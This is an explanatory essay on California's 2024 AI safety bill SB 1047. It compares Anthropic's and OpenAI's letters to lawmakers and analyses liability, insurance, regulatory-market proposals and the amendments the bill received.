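# Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 letters to California lawmakers on SB 1047

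## The bill and the three letters

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

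Two of the companies that the bill would have regulated wrote to state officials while the legislature was considering it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July to ask for a long list of changes and again in August to tell the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote once, in August, to oppose the bill and ask for federal rules instead. Both companies had already adopted voluntary safety plans much like those the bill would have required.

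### What the bill covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (the elementary calculations that adjust a model's internal numbers) and that computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million counted as the developer of a new covered model.

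The state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would have reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027. The dollar figures could rise only with inflation unless lawmakers passed a new law. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed an earlier version of the bill and said it targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

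The catastrophes at issue were "critical harms", and the bill listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same toll from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
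- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for a chatbot that repeated a public textbook. The bill also excluded harms from software that contained the model if the model did not materially contribute to them.

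### What developers had to do

Many of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The committee's staff stressed this in June because open-source programmers feared that the bill would require a kill switch in the models they used.

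The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's central document. It had to set out the developer's safeguards, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the state's Attorney General the full version on request. The bill used "reasonable care", the test in negligence law, as its standard throughout.

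Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

Other duties lasted as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026, an independent auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It could not retaliate against employees, contractors or unpaid advisers working on these risks who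 took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection also covered warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a very large cluster had to find out who its biggest customers were and whether they intended to train a covered model. The threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

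### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General was responsible for enforcing the bill and could sue developers. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. These penalties applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without meeting that condition, and so could ask a judge to make a developer comply before any harm had occurred.

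Besides resetting the thresholds, GovOps would have issued binding rules for auditors and non-binding guidance for developers, both consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve these rules before they took effect. Its seats would have included one for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and one for an expert in weapons of mass destruction, and no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

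### The plans the companies already had

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for handling the dangers of its most advanced models. The company tests each new generation for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The plan sets thresholds in advance, and when a model crosses one, the company is supposed to add safeguards and tighten security. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) named four of these plans: its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a smaller AI company. Sixteen companies had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such plans.

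Anthropic called the bill's SSP "broadly similar in spirit" to these frameworks. The Assembly privacy committee's staff used the resemblance to argue for the bill, which in their view mostly asked developers to do what they already claimed to be doing.

A company can, however, rewrite or drop a voluntary plan when it likes. In its August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) also pointed out that some developers had no plan, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. The bill would have added a legal duty to follow the plan as written, an outside auditor, and an official with the power to sue.

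Anthropic reported in July that it had applied the RSP to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company able to train a covered model. It also reported that the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. The reasonable burden supports making such plans compulsory, but the ambiguities, which Anthropic's July letter relied on heavily, are a reason not to let a state agency dictate what the plans contain.

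### From introduction to veto

The bill met little resistance in its first months, passing the Senate 32 to 1 according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The final Assembly vote was closer, with 48 ayes and 16 noes listed in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the chamber's official record. Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote on the bill. The dates of each version of the bill come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and the date of the veto comes from CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a page in the news organisation's database of state legislation.

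| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 and 23 April | Two Senate policy committees pass it, 9–0 and 11–0 |
| 21 May | The full Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee passes it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it, 9–1 |
| 23 July | Anthropic sends its "Support if Amended" letter |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments |
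| 19 August | The amended text appears |
| 21 August | Anthropic writes to the governor; OpenAI writes to Wiener |
| 22 August | Lawmakers amend the bill once more |
| 28 August | The full Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the Assembly's version |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Companies, unions and advocacy groups usually try to influence a California bill by sending a position letter to its author or to the committee about to hear it. The letter has no legal force, but the position given in its subject line matters because committee staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analysis that members read before they vote. In June, for example, the privacy committee's analysis named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the sponsors and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. A writer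 who chooses "support if amended" is offering to back the bill in return for particular changes.

Anthropic made its offer when it was most likely to influence the bill. A bill that would cost the state money has to pass an appropriations committee in each house after it clears the policy committees. These committees hold the costlier bills on a "suspense file" and then decide them together, passing some as they are, passing others only with amendments, and stopping the rest. SB 1047 had already gone onto the Senate's suspense file on 6 May and come off it, amended, ten days later. By late July the bill had only the Appropriations Committee left to clear in the Assembly, which is why Anthropic called it "the final committee". Members could still amend the bill on the floor, and did on 22 August, but the session ended on 31 August, which left little time for bargaining.

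### The three letters

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's lead for state and local policy, signed the letter of 23 July. He addressed it to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied it to Wiener. Anthropic stated twice that it did not support the bill as it stood, although the label can make the letter look like an endorsement. It asked for fifteen changes, nine of which it called minor. They would have reduced the bill to what Anthropic called its "safety core", the idea that developers should have a plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. To give them that reason, Anthropic proposed replacing most state enforcement before a catastrophe with liability after one. It promised to support the bill only if lawmakers adopted every change.

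Lawmakers adopted some of Anthropic's proposed changes. On 21 August, a week before the Assembly's floor vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. This time the subject line did not state a position. Amodei placed the amended bill "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's preferred version. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. Much of the rest is a list of pros and cons, followed by general advice on regulating AI. Amodei did not ask the governor to sign the bill. The letter is favourable, but calling Anthropic a supporter of the final bill goes slightly beyond what the company wrote.

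OpenAI's letter bears the same date, and its subject line ends in "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, addressed it to Wiener and sent copies to Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and the members of the Assembly, who had not yet voted. OpenAI (2024) agreed with the bill's aim, the safe development of frontier systems, and thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion. It proposed no amendments because redrafting could not resolve its main objection, that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

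Anthropic's July letter addressed the 3 July version of the bill. Both August letters addressed the 19 August version, which lawmakers amended the day after the letters. That amendment seems to have been slight, since the official digests of the 19 and 22 August versions, which CalMatters reproduces, are nearly identical. The August letters can therefore fairly be judged against the final bill.

Neither company denied that AI might one day cause the kinds of harm the bill listed. Anthropic put serious misuse perhaps one to three years away, between August 2025 and August 2027. OpenAI gave no date and argued about which level of government should deal with the threat. Anthropic regarded the testing of dangerous capabilities as a young science in which the state could easily write bad rules, while OpenAI raised no objection to the tests themselves. Anthropic thought companies like itself could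 likely manage the amended bill's burden. OpenAI did not estimate what compliance would cost a developer, but it predicted that innovation would slow and many engineers would leave California.

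## Anthropic's proposal of liability after harm

Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters that companies would not manage catastrophic risk well enough on their own, and wrote in its July letter that regulation should supply the incentives they lacked. Its main objection was that the July version of the bill let the Attorney General sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic called "pre-harm enforcement". It proposed replacing most of this enforcement with a "deterrence model", under which a developer chooses its own precautions and is liable if defects in them contribute to a catastrophe.

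### Why Anthropic wanted the state to wait

Regulators can write detailed rules for aircraft and cars because engineers in those industries largely agree on what works. Anthropic argued that AI safety had no such agreement and that its best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind and less than a year old, and its first use had exposed many ambiguities.

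The July bill would have created the Frontier Model Division (FMD) to issue guidance, standards and best practices for developers. Anthropic objected that the FMD's mandate was broad and vague, that state officials had no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and that an office with so much latitude might follow a political agenda. Under these conditions, the FMD would run a substantial risk of setting bad standards, which would waste companies' effort and could lock the whole industry into poor methods.

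Anthropic therefore wanted the state to hold developers liable for catastrophes and let them choose their own precautions. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to look for precautions that work, and it can change them as soon as it learns something, without waiting for an agency to revise a rule. Anthropic thought this would also appeal to people who honestly doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could skip the precautions, "though they do so at their own peril".

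The proposal came down to four rules:

- A developer of a model costing more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP, but decides for itself what goes in it.
- Before any harm, the state may act only if the developer fails to write, publish or follow an SSP, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
- If a catastrophe happens, the quality of the SSP counts in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care.
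- A developer whose defective SSP materially contributed to the catastrophe shares the liability, even if somebody else carried out the attack.

The July bill was less prescriptive than Anthropic's account suggests. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, a message of support from four professors, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require developers to get an agency's permission before training. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly notes that the bill laid down the structure of a testing plan but not the details of the tests. Developers only had to "consider" the FMD's guidance.

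Even so, a company that ignored the guidance would have known that a jury might hear about it. Under the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the FMD would also have drafted model jury instructions, including advice on how jurors should use its regulations.

A harder problem for Anthropic is that liability also needs a standard. Its fourth rule compares the developer's SSP with "best practices or relevant standards", which Anthropic itself argued did not yet exist. It expected them to emerge as companies published their plans and learned from experience. A court in 2030 would know more than a regulator writing rules in 2025, including what had gone wrong, but standards would have time to develop only if the catastrophe came late enough. In August Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might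 start to make sense in two to three years, and it estimated that serious misuse might already have begun by then. If both estimates were right, the first catastrophe could easily come before there was a settled standard to judge it by.

### Negligence law and the laptop

The proposal relies on tort law, which lets people recover money from someone who wrongfully harmed them, and in particular on negligence. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care (the care a sensible person would take in its position), that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm produced a real loss.

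An AI developer's best defence would usually be to dispute causation, because most of the feared harms involve a crime committed by someone else. Courts hesitate to make one party pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but they sometimes do so when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock after a series of burglaries. In California, each party at fault can owe the victims' whole economic loss, so a negligent company may end up paying the share of a criminal who has disappeared or has no money.

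Anthropic argued that developers owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent them. It explained why by comparing AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, Anthropic argued, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. AI developers, however, can in principle train their models to refuse to take part.

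The comparison with a laptop maker identifies a real difference, at least for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close a customer's account, none of which a laptop maker can do after the sale. The difference shrinks once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away. The developer then has little more control than the laptop maker, so its duty has to attach to the decision to release. The words "in principle" also matter, since a duty to prevent misuse means little if no available training prevents it reliably. The comparison is strongest as an argument for requiring developers to try to prevent misuse.

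It is unclear how much of this would have been new law. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a commentary that supported the amended bill, went further and argued that under existing law, a careless developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe would face lawsuits and probably lose badly. On this view, the bill's main contributions after a disaster were the SSP, as evidence of how careful the company had been, and the Attorney General's clear right to sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) more cautiously calls it plausible that developers would be liable for a large portion of the damage. Clarifying the law has some value in itself, because the threat of a lawsuit changes a company's behavior only if the company expects to lose.

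### One attack under three versions of the bill

A hypothetical case illustrates the dispute in practice. A company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and publishes a weak SSP. In it, the company promises to "consider" the danger of cyberattacks but doesn't specify any tests or any result that would stop a release. The company follows the plan and describes it honestly. In 2027 a criminal group gets precise instructions from the model that it could not have found elsewhere and attacks part of California's power grid. The attack causes $600 million in damage, enough to count as a critical harm.

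The table compares the July bill, Anthropic's proposal and the enrolled bill, meaning the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor.

| Version | What the state could do before the attack | What could happen after it |
|---|---|---|
| July bill | Sue for a fine of up to $20 million, because the SSP gives no "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | A fine, damages, and a court order to modify, shut down or delete the model |
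| Anthropic's proposal | Nothing, unless the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Shared liability for the $600 million, with the SSP's quality counting against the company |
| Enrolled bill | Ask a judge to order the company to fix its SSP, but seek no fine unless the threat is imminent | A fine of up to $20 million, damages and a court order, with the SSP's quality counting against the company |

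After the attack, the three versions differ little. The fine is only about 3 percent of the loss, so damages account for most of the threat in each. Both bills allowed punitive damages, which California courts can award on top of compensation when a defendant has acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Under the enrolled bill, courts were to treat four factors as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks.

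The main disagreement is about the period before the attack. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Attorney General could read the plan, see that it contained no tests for cyberattack abilities, and still have no grounds to act, because the company was following its plan. The LessWrong post argued that this change removed the bill's main mechanism for preventing catastrophes. It also acknowledged that the mechanism could impose unjustified economic costs, and that it was "extremely unclear" whether the state would have used it well.

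If the company had instead published a strong SSP and then quietly skipped the tests, Anthropic's proposal would have been stricter than the enrolled bill. Anthropic thought the state should be able to act before harm occurred if a company failed to follow its SSP, although its letter did not specify the penalties. Under the enrolled bill, the same breach could have led only to a court order, unless the threat was imminent.

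Under the July bill, the state could seek fines before any harm but could get orders against a model only after harm or in the face of imminent risk. The enrolled bill reversed this, allowing early orders but delaying fines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (2024) that the amended bill was basically usable only after something really bad had happened. That overstates the change, since a judge could still have ordered a company to repair its plan before any harm. But an order without a fine is a weak deterrent, because a company could wait until the state sued and then comply. Anthropic had the opposite worry about the power to seek early orders, calling it "a vector for overreach".

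### Damages larger than the company

A plaintiff can collect only what the defendant has. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof", and a commenter on the LessWrong post applied the idea to Anthropic's letter. A developer with access to $5 billion can pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of liability gives it the right incentive, but it cannot pay for a $400 billion disaster.

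Suppose, purely for illustration, that a precaution costs $100 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $400 billion catastrophe. On average it prevents a loss of $400 million, so a company that had to bear the whole loss would buy it. But a company with $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution saves it only $5 million on average. If liability is its only reason to be careful, it will not buy the precaution. The $600 million attack on the power grid would not create this problem, because the same company could pay for all of the damage.

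The leading developers were already worth more than $5 billion in 2024, which raises the limit on the damages they could pay but doesn't remove it. A company's market value is not cash, and it would collapse if the company's model had just caused a national disaster. The bill would have stopped companies from deliberately evading liability. Courts could have ignored corporate formalities if affiliated companies had arranged themselves to avoid liability, and developers could not have shifted their liability to customers by contract. But these rules could not have ensured that a company had enough money to pay for the largest disasters.

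The commenter thought the main question was whether several disasters small enough for a developer to pay for would come well before a much larger one. If they did, the industry could learn from early lawsuits to be careful. If AI abilities advanced so quickly that the first catastrophe was also enormous, the industry would learn this too late.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a modest harm that was a near miss for something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose the same company's carelessness creates a 1-in-10 chance of a $50 million accident and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the $400 billion catastrophe. The company could never pay $395 billion of the catastrophe's damage, which is an expected loss of $395 million at 1-in-1,000 odds. To charge the company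 for that expected loss through the accident alone, a court would have to award an extra $3.95 billion, 79 times the accident's actual damage.

According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. The paper adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that the signal to companies would be indirect and noisy.

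Insurance is a more conventional answer. If developers had to insure themselves against catastrophic liability, an insurer would read the weak SSP before the attack and charge more or refuse cover. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought this was more likely to work than liability alone, provided insurers priced the risk accurately and the disasters were small enough for the insurer to survive. Neither the bill nor Anthropic's July proposal would have required insurance, but in August Anthropic listed regulating insurance among the "harder incentives" a state could use.

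Private insurers also have a limit on the losses they can cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government become the insurer of last resort, and cites existing US schemes for terrorism and nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also takes nuclear power as its precedent. US reactor operators must carry liability insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, and in return the law caps what they owe. The precedent only partly supports Anthropic, which wanted liability to replace most pre-harm enforcement, because nuclear operators are subject to both. A federal regulator licenses and inspects every American reactor, and can fine its operator for unsafe practices even when no accident follows.

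### Proving that the plan was to blame

A developer that can pay may still avoid liability if the victims cannot prove causation. The criminals in the invented case might also have used a second company's model, a stolen manual and a former grid engineer. Under Anthropic's rule, the victims would have to show that a defect in the SSP materially contributed to the attack, not only that the model helped. In practice, they would have to argue that a proper test would have revealed the model's ability to help, that the company would then have blocked such requests, and that the attackers would have had no easy substitute. The company could dispute each of these claims. If it expected to win half of such cases, the threat of liability would be half as strong.

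As a partial remedy, both bills required developers to take steps, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that a model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, could be accurately traced back to it. Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to delete this duty. But under the limits Anthropic proposed on pre-harm enforcement, the state could have enforced the duty before an attack only if the developer had chosen to include it in its SSP. A developer that had not kept the necessary records could not recreate them after an attack.

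Someone also has to decide whether the SSP was good enough, and the LessWrong post questioned whether courts would do this better than the FMD. Judges and jurors are harder for an industry to capture than a small specialised agency, but they are almost certain to lack technical expertise. Expert witnesses can provide some of that expertise, and a court could compare the SSP with other companies' published plans.

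A poor safety plan looks reasonable by comparison if every company has one. In *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them at the time. The enrolled bill left courts free to reason the same way, since comparison with other developers was only one factor.

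### Irreparable harm and the incentive to gamble

Compensation works best for losses that money can replace. After a biological attack, damages could support the families of the dead but could not undo the deaths, and a large enough catastrophe could leave no functioning courts to award anything. The LessWrong post observed that reproducible tests, broad protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits over inadequate SSPs all have drawbacks, but make more sense if the aim is to prevent an irrecoverable disaster. According to the post, Anthropic's requests were not what one would expect from a company mainly worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss), though the bill also seemed unclear about whether this was its purpose.

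Anthropic's proposal also depends on companies weighing a distant loss calmly, and competition makes this harder. *AI Safety Newsletter #40* (2024), published by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as worrying that companies would not solve these risks while "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". A company that releases a model first profits immediately. If a catastrophe follows years later, its shareholders lose only their investment, and other people bear the rest of the loss. A company close to failure has even less to lose and may gamble on a release that a healthy competitor would delay.

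Liability is weakest as a deterrent for developers who do not believe in the danger. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will spend almost nothing to avoid the resulting lawsuit, however large the damages. Anthropic presented it as an advantage of its proposal that sceptics could skip precautions "at their own peril". But the sceptics would be risking only their money, and most of the people in danger would have had no say in the decision. Rules enforced before harm occurs have the advantage of applying to all developers, whatever they believe about the risk.

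The main reply is that rules written by people who do not understand the technology may be worse than an imperfect incentive. This argument is serious, and it would be decisive if the state's only alternative were to dictate technical methods. But the July bill also let the state challenge a plan that was inadequate by any standard, such as the invented SSP with no tests. Recognising that such a plan is bad takes much less expertise than designing a good one. The argument is therefore much stronger against detailed standards than against a power to reject the worst plans, and Anthropic's proposal would have removed both.

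### Honesty rules and private regulators

Anthropic's proposal kept some protection before harm, since companies would still have had to publish their plans, follow them and tell the truth about them. Mowshowitz regarded transparency as the amended bill's main addition to existing law. Outsiders could read a weak SSP, criticise it and put pressure on the company, and the Attorney General could go to court if the situation became serious enough. Anthropic itself doubted that publicity would be enough, and warned in August that companies under a pure transparency rule could announce very weak practices and face only the "very soft incentive of public disapproval".

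The exception for imminent catastrophic risk would have been the state's most important remaining power to act before harm. Other parts of Anthropic's July proposal would have made the exception harder to use, because officials would have been less likely to learn of such a risk. The proposal would have abolished the FMD, to which companies were supposed to report safety incidents. It would also have limited the bill's whistleblower protection to reports about false statements or breaches of a company's SSP. An employee who thought a model was dangerous, although the company was following its SSP, would have had to rely on existing labour law.

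In August Anthropic suggested another route, a system of private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. Its letter linked to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They had published an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, in 2020, and have since revised the 2023 paper.

In their model, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private companies or non-profits to achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators, which can set requirements, monitor the developer and impose fines. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits their results and can revoke the licence of any that falls short, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

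In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group licenses companies whose methods justify high confidence that the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists make the most dangerous toxins. The group makes this general principle more specific as the science improves. If a similar system had existed for cyberattacks, the developer in the invented case would have had to satisfy an outside tester well before 2027, even if its own SSP promised little.

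The two authors agree with Anthropic that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements. But they also see a "democratic deficit" in letting companies decide for themselves how much risk the public must accept. They think governments should oversee the outcomes that safety work aims at, and corporate managers should not have the final word. This is an argument against Anthropic's July proposal to leave the content of an SSP entirely to the developer.

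Hadfield and Clark acknowledge two ways their system could fail. If only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, there may be too little business to support competing regulators. A regulator that needs customers may also help them cheat. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which the law shielded from liability for their errors, and the Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Their remedy is a government with the money and technical knowledge to tell a strict regulator from a lax one. Under their system, California would therefore still have needed an expert public body, but that body would have judged regulators' results instead of writing rules for the models.

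## The amendments and Anthropic's later judgment

On 15 August 2024, just over three weeks after Anthropic's July letter, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that Wiener had written partly in response to the company. Anthropic said that day it would review the new language when it became available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

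### What became of the fifteen requests

The table compares each request in Anthropic's July letter with the California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill and with the amended bill. The last changes, on 22 August, do not affect the outcomes because they seemed to concern only the composition of the Board of Frontier Models, according to a law-firm update on LexBlog. The first six rows are the main requests, and the other nine are ones Anthropic called minor.

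| Anthropic's request | Bill of 3 July | Amended bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, let the state act only over a missing, unpublished or unfollowed SSP, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for any violation; orders against a model only after harm or in the face of imminent risk | Fines for developers only after harm or in the face of imminent risk; orders for any violation | Partly met |
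| Count the SSP's quality in judging reasonable care | Only a topic for model jury instructions | One of four factors in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the FMD and let GovOps raise the threshold for covered models | FMD with twelve tasks | No FMD; GovOps resets the computing thresholds, issues guidance and writes binding audit rules | Partly met |
| Drop uniform pricing | Public, uniform price lists for covered models and large computing clusters | No such rule | Met |
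| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Still required, with much smaller fines | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about an SSP or breaches of it | Protection for reports of any breach of safety duties, or of any dangerously risky model | Same scope | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | SSP names specific tests and results before training, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them | SSP identifies a testing procedure; developer records repeatable tests before release | Partly met |
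| Remove a possible catch-22 that blocked outside testing of an untested model | Developer assesses the model before any use | Developer may use the model for evaluation first | Met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all category | No exclusion; catch-all included | Catch-all kept; developers' duties give way where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Partly met |
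| Publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the state | SSP and other documents go to the FMD | Developer publishes a redacted SSP, but also sends it to the Attorney General | Partly met |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors give notices and run their own reporting process | Developer does both; contractors still may not retaliate | Partly met |
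| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage of a few copies | Courts may order deletion | No mention of either | Partly met |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

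Anthropic was not necessarily the only cause of the changes that met its requests. In June, more than 100 startups signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator arguing that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). That fear was exaggerated, because perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits startups as well as larger companies with the removal of the uniform pricing requirement. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, so the overview gives the sponsors' account of the changes.

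Lawmakers adopted Anthropic's proposed $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning, but not its proposal to raise that minimum to 10% of the original model's cost for more expensive models. Under the July text, anyone who spent 3 × 10^25 operations on further training of a covered model became its developer, with all the duties that followed. As computing prices fell, this rule would have applied to smaller and smaller companies. The new minimum prevented that, and no agency could lower it. For a $100 million model, both Anthropic's rule and the bill's set the minimum at $10 million. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's minimum would have been $100 million, while the bill's was still $10 million.

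The request about contractors had a sound basis. Read literally, the July text required every contractor of a developer, even a caterer, to run an anonymous reporting process for its own staff. Instead of requiring contractors to run their own processes, the amended bill required the developer to open its process to contractors' employees who worked on covered models.

Anthropic's objection to the customer checks was weaker. It told lawmakers that the checks duplicated "existing federal requirements", but the US Commerce Department had only proposed its rule, in January 2024, and the proposal concerned foreign customers. Lawmakers kept the checks but cut the maximum fine for a first violation from 10 percent of a model's training cost, or at least $10 million, to $50,000. Unlike a developer's fine, this fine did not depend on any harm, so the limit Anthropic had sought on fines before any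 harm occurred did not cover cloud providers. It also did not cover auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly.

Anthropic worried that the July wording on whistleblowers would encourage spurious complaints, and that these would leak its intellectual property. The wording protected only reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, not disclosures to the press. The August amendments also required these officials to redact confidential information before publishing a complaint, which addressed much of the worry about leaks without narrowing what employees could report.

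### How close the bill came to "halfway"

Lawmakers fully met four of the fifteen requests, partly met eight and refused three. If a partly met request counts as half, Anthropic got 8 out of 15, or 53 percent. Of the six main requests, lawmakers met two, partly met two and refused two. Amodei's word "halfway" fits this count well. Anthropic's fuller description in August was that lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments and left out many others. That fits less well, because lawmakers usually gave the company part of what it had asked for.

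Counting the amendments also gives a reporting deadline the same weight as the rules on enforcement. Lawmakers rejected Anthropic's central demand that the state not judge the content of an SSP until a catastrophe had happened. They delayed only the fines, and by less than Anthropic wanted. A violation that caused one injury, some property damage or a theft would have been enough for a fine.

"Halfway" also suggests that every amendment moved the bill toward Anthropic's version, and several moved it elsewhere:

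- Yearly audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text.
- The state's rules for auditors became binding, and developers had to publish redacted audit reports.
- The July text had prohibited commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended bill prohibited every use except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not have put such a model to work on its own software.
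- Courts could issue orders against developers before any harm.

Amodei objected to the new audit rules and the early court orders. He did not mention the ban on internal use, although it would have directly restricted how a company like his could work with its own most advanced models.

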